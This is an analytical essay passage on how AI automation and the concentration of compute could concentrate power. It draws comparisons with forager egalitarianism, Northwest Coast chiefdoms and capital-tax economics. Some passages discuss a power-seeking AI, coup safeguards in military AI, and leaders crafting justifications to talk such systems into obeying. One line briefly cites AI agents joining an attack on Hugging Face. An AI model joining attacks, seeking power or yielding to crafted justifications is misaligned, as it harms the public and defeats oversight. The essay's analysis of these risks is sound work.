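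Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and more than 90% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Both outlets report that human code review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind those percentages.

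The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

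The bottleneck in code review follows from a rule called Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining part of a process limits how much faster the whole can go. Suppose that AI did 80% of a company's work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed. The whole would then go

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

times as fast, and no faster. (Writing 80% of the code is much less than doing 80% of the work, so this overstates what Anthropic has achieved.) The people doing the last 20% would have a lot of leverage, because everything would stop without them. But a leader who once needed the cooperation of 100 employees might now need only 20, and could more easily pick those 20 for their loyalty. Partial automation can therefore make each remaining worker more powerful while most people lose their say.

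The OpenAI staff revolt in 2023 might have ended differently if AI could already have done the employees' work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers itself on a path towards companies in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If such a company could already replace the other 9,900, their threat to resign would give them little leverage.

Replacement has gone less far elsewhere. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, finds that the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Accounting for these failures changes which jobs look exposed, though Claude can still do large parts of some, such as data entry. The summary of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* predicts "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring junior staff and then lay people off level by level. Physical work is further behind because robots can't yet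 match people at most physical tasks. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

An AI system seeking power on its own would face the same obstacle. It would need people to maintain power stations, make chips and repair data centres, and they could refuse once they knew what it was doing. As robots improve, this protection would weaken, and so would the protection workers have against human rulers.

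No government or large company can yet do without people's cooperation. But Claude's share of research leadership went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the people inside AI companies could lose their leverage well before most soldiers or civil servants do. That would be a serious loss, because they are the people most likely to notice a secret loyalty.

### Whether the powerful would still trade and keep the law

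A very powerful party might still gain from trading with others and respecting their property. *Three Notions of “Power”*, by John Wentworth, distinguishes dominance from bargaining power, the ability to get things by offering something in return. Wentworth expects highly capable AI systems to rely much less on dominance, which he considers a crude way for less capable creatures to avoid damaging fights. Large hierarchies work badly because everything has to wait for the few people at the top, while markets spread information and incentives much better. He also suspects that a government that only wanted resources would protect property, enforce contracts and charge moderate taxes. He notes that autocracies tend to fall behind market economies in industry and eventually in military strength.

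Economists have long known that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can do a job at a cost of 5, including the profit its owner loses by not using it elsewhere. The owner gains by paying a person 4 to do the job, but would never pay more than 5, and a person may need 20 to live on. Trade can therefore continue after people can no longer live on what they earn from their work.

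A commenter replying to Wentworth argues that a dominant AI wouldn't need a market, because it could handle everything itself. Wentworth's comparison with autocracies also becomes less reassuring if AI replaces workers. Autocrats do badly partly because they need knowledge and effort from people who have little reason to offer either, whereas obedient AI systems might supply both. Law could still survive if several powerful parties remained and none could defeat the others, because they would need rules for dealing with each other. People who owned property might benefit from those rules, but the powerful would have no need to extend them to people who owned nothing.

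### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If machines replace soldiers who might refuse orders, perhaps developers could build the machines to refuse some orders too. Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups. Military systems would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a commander insisted it was legal. This would be a major change, because current military AI follows instructions and relies on human operators to judge whether those instructions are lawful.

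Copies of one model would tend to refuse or obey together, more than soldiers do. Suppose that each of a thousand soldiers independently has a 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order. About 100 will refuse, so a plot that 50 refusals would stop will almost certainly fail. If a thousand identical machines have the same 10% chance but all decide alike, the plot succeeds 90% of the time. Real soldiers influence each other, which makes them less dependable than this example implies. If training raised the machines' chance of refusal to 99%, they would be an excellent safeguard, since none of them would wait to see what the others did.

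Reaching 99% would be difficult, and so would confirming it. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face show how unreliable current systems can be. Davidson and his co-authors worry that a leader could use AI to write legal justifications that persuade military systems to obey. A leader with his own copy of the model could test justifications in private until one worked, which no general can do with his soldiers.

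The law may be unclear. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each declare the other's orders illegal. An AI system may also know too little to tell a lawful emergency measure from the start of a coup. Some dangerous acts, such as inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, may not be crimes, so developers would have to prohibit them separately.

Somebody has to decide what military AI systems will refuse to do. If the developer decides, a private company gets a veto over the army, and if the head of state decides, the rules won't restrain him. A legislature could write the rules and courts could settle disputes about them, but engineers would still have to train the models to comply, and whoever directed the engineers would have a good deal of control. Forethought therefore wants several independent parties to see the full instructions these systems receive, and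 many groups to test how the systems behave. It also suggests that AI systems alert outside bodies when someone asks for help with a coup.

A drawback of reliable refusal is that a machine no commander can talk out of its rules may also be hard to correct when the rules are wrong. Davidson and his co-authors propose a human-controlled off switch that the model cannot override. It could stop machines that had joined a coup, but a plotter who gained control of it could also disable machines defending the government.

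They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an armed uprising at home. A would-be ruler would then still need people willing to shoot their compatriots. The rule would protect citizens only if he couldn't secretly change the machines' instructions and the human army remained strong enough to resist the machines.

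## Storable wealth and the accumulation of computing power

A ruler who fears his soldiers will refuse an order can pay them to stay loyal if he has the wealth to do so. Mobile foragers seldom have such wealth. A man who kills a giraffe can't use it to support a dozen followers for a season, because the meat rots, a moving camp can carry little of it, and his neighbours will ask for the rest.

### Why a good hunter stays no richer than a bad one

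In 1982, James Woodburn divided hunter-gatherer economies into two kinds. In an immediate-return economy, people eat their food within a few days of getting it, store none, and use tools they can easily replace. In a delayed-return economy, they hold rights over assets that pay off over months or years. P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* reproduces his list of these assets: equipment that takes a lot of work to make, such as boats, weirs and beehives; processed food stored in fixed dwellings; wild plants and herds that people have tended; and men's rights to give their female relatives in marriage. Almost all farming is also delayed-return. People with such assets need others to help manage and guard them, so they enter long commitments, and some come to depend on others.

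Immediate-return foragers stay equal partly because food rots and possessions are heavy to carry, but also because custom prevents hoarding. They know how to dry meat into light strips that keep, and a few men kill most of the large animals, so without this custom a good hunter could build up a store and attract dependents. People also disapprove of hoarding beads, arrowheads and arrow poison, which weigh almost nothing.

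Any surplus soon disappears through demand sharing, in which people ask, often loudly, for part of what someone has, and he can hardly refuse. The !Kung call someone who refuses "far-hearted" and press him to give until it hurts. Thomson and colleagues explain that some anthropologists describe the practice as "tolerated theft", because meat is worth less to its holder once he has more than he can store. Suppose that a hunter's family can eat 20 kilos of a 200-kilo carcass before it spoils. The other 180 kilos are worth little to him and a lot to his hungry neighbours, so he has little reason to fight over them. If he could store the meat for a year, he would have a reason to defend all of it.

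The Hadza also redistribute possessions by gambling. In large camps, men spend more time gambling than getting food, and they stake metal-headed arrows, knives, axes and beads. But a man never stakes his bow or the plain arrows he uses for birds and small animals, so he can still feed and protect himself however badly he loses.

Woodburn thought people could detach themselves from property this thoroughly only in a simple foraging economy, because doing so anywhere else would make them poorer. Nobody would spend years building a chip factory if others could take the chips as soon as they were made.

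### From a salmon run to a chief

*Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli, 2022) describes how leveling can break down when resources are worth defending. The breakdown requires dense, predictable patches of food, some much better than others. A family that holds one of the best patches can let other people use it in return for labour, tribute or help in war. It can then use what it gains to win allies and supporters, and leave the patch to its children. Rich resources alone don't start this process, because nobody needs a patron if every family has an equally good patch.

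Salmon on the Northwest Coast of North America met these conditions. They provided half the diet or more in most societies there, but each run lasted only a month or two, and people caught the fish mainly at the mouths of streams. There were often so many fish that the hard part was processing them. A chief whose family owned a fishing site could direct this work and control much of the stored food. These societies did not farm, but they had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves. Commoners, unlike slaves, could move to another group where they had relatives, which limited what a chief could demand of them.

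In *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*, Smith and Codding (2021) compared 89 societies along the Pacific coast of North America. They scored each society's hierarchy from 0 to 3, with one point each for ranked kin groups, unequal distribution of food and slavery. After controlling for shared history and the influence of neighbours, they found that the best predictors of hierarchy were measures of where and when food was available. Societies that relied more on fish and less on land plants and animals tended to be more hierarchical.

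Group size explains the pattern less well. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli point out that Northwest Coast groups were smaller on average than those in California, where hereditary inequality was mostly slight or absent. This fits poorly with Caticha and colleagues' model, in which larger groups turn to a central leader. Size may affect ownership, though. *The economics of early inequality* cites a comparison of 157 foraging societies in which larger local groups more often claimed to own the places where they got food. The relationship was strong for groups that relied on plants or aquatic food but not for those that relied on hunting, perhaps because game animals move around.

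Growing food does not necessarily produce inequality either. In earlier work, Eric Alden Smith and other anthropologists were surprised to find that wealth was no more unequal among people who garden than among hunter-gatherers, and no more likely to pass from parents to children. Among herders, wealth was about as unequal, and about as likely to be inherited, as among settled farmers.

These comparisons show which conditions occur together but don't establish which came first. In *Many Seasons Ago*, Wengrow and Graeber study the same coast and argue that anthropologists have badly underrated foragers' political creativity. They attribute the contrast between California and the Northwest Coast partly to neighbours defining themselves against each other. Both accounts could be right, because a salmon stream makes it possible for a chief to hold power but doesn't force anyone to accept him.

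Central leaders and differences in wealth appeared among the !Kung who settled, so their case lets us compare one people before and after a change in its way of life. Robert Hitchcock reported in 1982 that those who settled came to rely on stored food, compete over territory and share within narrower circles. They also needed new ways to resolve serious conflicts, since they could no longer move apart. But settling made leaving harder as well as making storage easier, so we can't tell from this case which change did more to produce the new leaders. San who settled in the central Kalahari, however, kept much of their egalitarian tradition.

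### Which AI assets can an owner hoard?

The comparison with AI is an inference, since Woodburn and Smith were not writing about it. A salmon stream made a chief powerful because his family could hold it for generations, keep others out, reward supporters with its proceeds and use those proceeds to gain more. The table shows whether the same is true of the main AI assets.

| Asset | How long does it keep its value? | Can the owner keep others out? | Can it become force? | Can it produce more of itself? |
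|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Weeks or months at the frontier | Yes, unless someone steals or imitates it | Only with chips to run it | It can help build its successor |
| Open-weight model | Weeks or months at the frontier | No | Only with chips to run it | It can help anyone build a successor |
| AI chips | A few years | Yes | Yes, by running more agents | Only through the income or research they produce |
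| Data-centre site with a power supply | Decades | Yes | Only with chips | Only through the income it produces |
| Money and shares | As long as the law protects them | Yes | Yes, if someone will sell | Yes, through investment |

Chips are the most worrying of these because they can be turned into force so directly. A chief had to feed his supporters, who could still desert him, but a company with spare chips can just start more agents. Under the square law, doubling the number of agents quadruples their strength.

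Ownership of chips is already concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone holds about a quarter, the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. These estimates are rough and the data miss some owners, but no company appears close to owning as much as all the others combined.

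These companies are also spending enough to stay ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) put the four companies' combined plans for the year 77% above 2025. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, later raised their plans. The largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, Colossus 2, could draw about 946 megawatts. That is nearly a tenth of the power needed to run all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, estimated at just over 10 gigawatts in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

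The companies with the best models often own little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. They are a little like the people who fished at a chief's stream in return for service, and the hardware's owners could in principle shut them out.

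However, OpenAI and Anthropic each rent computing power from more than one company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google, and OpenAI's are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. This gives them some of the protection that Northwest Coast commoners got from having relatives in several groups. Anthropic also planned to buy many of Google's specialized AI chips in 2026, which would make it less dependent on rented hardware but would also put more hardware in the hands of a leading developer.

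### Fish spoil, but the fishing site lasts

Much of what AI companies own loses value quickly. By January 2026, Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from its newer B300 chip and less than 10% from the H100, launched in 2022. This is only indirect evidence of ageing, because new sales don't show how long customers keep old chips running. Models lose their lead even sooner. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls several-fold a year. If a company trained the best model in the world and then stopped work, its rivals could soon match that model cheaply.

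The company keeps its advantage if it can go on buying. Suppose that chips lose a fraction d of their value each year. If a company buys the same amount every year, its stock eventually settles at

stock = yearly purchases / d

If one company buys 80 units a year and its rival buys 20, and a quarter of the value disappears each year, their stocks settle at 320 and 80. If half disappears, they settle at 160 and 40. Either way, the first company ends up with four times as much. Faster ageing erases the advantage of past purchases but not that of a larger budget.

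If both companies buy 20 units a year, ageing greatly narrows the first company's lead. If the first company starts with 100 units and the rival with none, after five years without ageing the first has 200 and the rival has 100. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, the first has 85 and the rival has 61.

Models and chips therefore resemble the salmon more than the stream. A closed model loses its value quickly, much like fresh salmon, while a chip is more like dried salmon, which keeps long enough to be worth guarding. The stream corresponds to the large income, priority with chip makers, and sites with an existing power supply that let a company replace its models and chips year after year. A company can keep these advantages for decades.

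More efficient software has a mixed effect too. If a given capability needs only a fifth of the computing power it did before, an owner of a million chips can run five times as many agents, but so can a hospital that owns ten chips, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The hospital may benefit more if it can now run enough agents to monitor its own network for intruders. But the extra agents also help the owner of a million chips if it wants to attack many targets at once.

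### Could capital concentrate without limit?

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that AI could remove a constraint on the growth of large fortunes. Capital means everything productive other than labour, such as tools, buildings and computers. Until now, people who accumulated capital eventually ran short of workers to use it, so returns on capital fell and wages rose. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that accumulation alone made inequality grow in the past, but that AI will probably make his claim true in the future.

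Their argument depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with technology held fixed,

capital's income / labour's income is proportional to (K / L)^(1 − 1/σ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labour. Suppose that capital receives a third of all income and that capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share drops to about 5%. If σ is 2, it rises to 61%, and another tenfold growth takes it to 83%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies as robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect σ to pass 1 once robots and AI can do all the work.

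Ownership would then determine income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved and earned at the same rates. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

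Wealth inequality would keep rising if the rich saved more or earned better returns, as they usually do. If the largest fortunes grow by 5% a year and everyone else's savings by 4%, the ratio between them doubles in about 72 years. If full automation raised these rates to 50% and 40%, the ratio would double in 10 years. Small investors also miss much of the fastest growth because young AI companies are often private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

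Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the prediction that labour's share of income will fall to zero, leaving a global tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Labour's share can also fall while workers get richer. If total income grows from 100 to 1,000 and wages grow from 60 to 120, labour's share drops from 60% to 12%, but workers can buy twice as much. This is a good answer to fears of poverty, but it is less reassuring about domination, because the owners' income has risen from 40 to 880 and they can now outbid everyone else for chips, land and political influence.

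Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income might even rise if people remained necessary for some important goods. So far, growth does not seem to come from capital reproducing itself without workers. If it did, they argue, each technical advance could permanently raise the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether this is changing.

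Mowshowitz's reply, *Dos Capital*, tries both to answer the essay on its own terms and to question its assumptions. One assumption that deserves questioning is that the richest people would keep what they own. A legal title to a billion robots is worth little if the robots, or the government whose army they serve, stop respecting it. A leveling coalition may need to worry more about who could seize the capital than about whose heirs will inherit it.

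### Counterparts of demand sharing

Taxes on capital are the most direct counterpart of demand sharing, but modern fortunes are much harder to share than a carcass in the middle of camp. An article from the University of Technology Sydney, *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance?* (2026), reports the economist Gabriel Zucman's figures for France, where working-class people pay an effective tax rate of about 45% and the ultra-rich pay 13%. Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026) describes his proposed remedy, a minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes of at least €100 million, which France debated in autumn 2025.

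Such a tax would stop the slow divergence in the earlier example, because it would cut the growth of fortunes from 5% to about 3%, slower than everyone else's savings. If fortunes grew at 50% and other savings at 40%, the tax would only delay the doubling of the ratio between them from 10 years to 14. Holding the ratio steady would take a tax of about 6.7% a year. A rate that works today could therefore be far too low in an automated economy.

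Capital can also move to avoid a tax. An existing data centre is hard to hide and can't leave the country, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Chips that age fast prevent a company from relying on old purchases, but they also make it easier to move, because the owner must replace them soon anyway.

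For this reason, Trammell and Patel want countries to tax capital together, though they worry that a tax haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew everyone who might punish it. Land can't be moved to a tax haven, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so taxing them could not hold inequality down for long. Trammell and Patel also favour heavier taxes on large inheritances, which would probably discourage saving less than taxes on the living would. Inheritance taxes would do little about wealth held inside a company, because a company can keep its assets indefinitely without passing them to heirs.

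Public compute would let researchers, hospitals and small firms use AI without a dominant company's permission. Its closest forager parallel is the bow that a Hadza man never gambles away, because it guarantees people a minimum, whatever the leader owns. But the minimum is currently very low. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the larger public AI supercomputers, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to the H100, about a thousandth of Google's holding. That could be enough to test models or look for security flaws, but not to compete with the leading companies. A government would also have to keep replacing the chips, and it could cut off its critics' access.

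Broad ownership could spread income while leaving power concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with a minority of its shares because his shares carry extra votes, so giving every citizen some ordinary shares would not change who directed its computers. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. Both changes would help people earn the returns that the rich now get. To limit domination, the new owners would also need votes, or some other way to stop the company from using its chips against them.

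A single redistribution would probably not last. China's communist government took wealth from the old elite after 1949 and tried to reverse the economic hierarchy. When the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s let people control more resources privately, families from that elite rose to the top again. Smith and colleagues take this as strong evidence that family ties had preserved their advantage. Foragers' neighbours ask for a share after every large kill, so foragers don't rely on a single redistribution.
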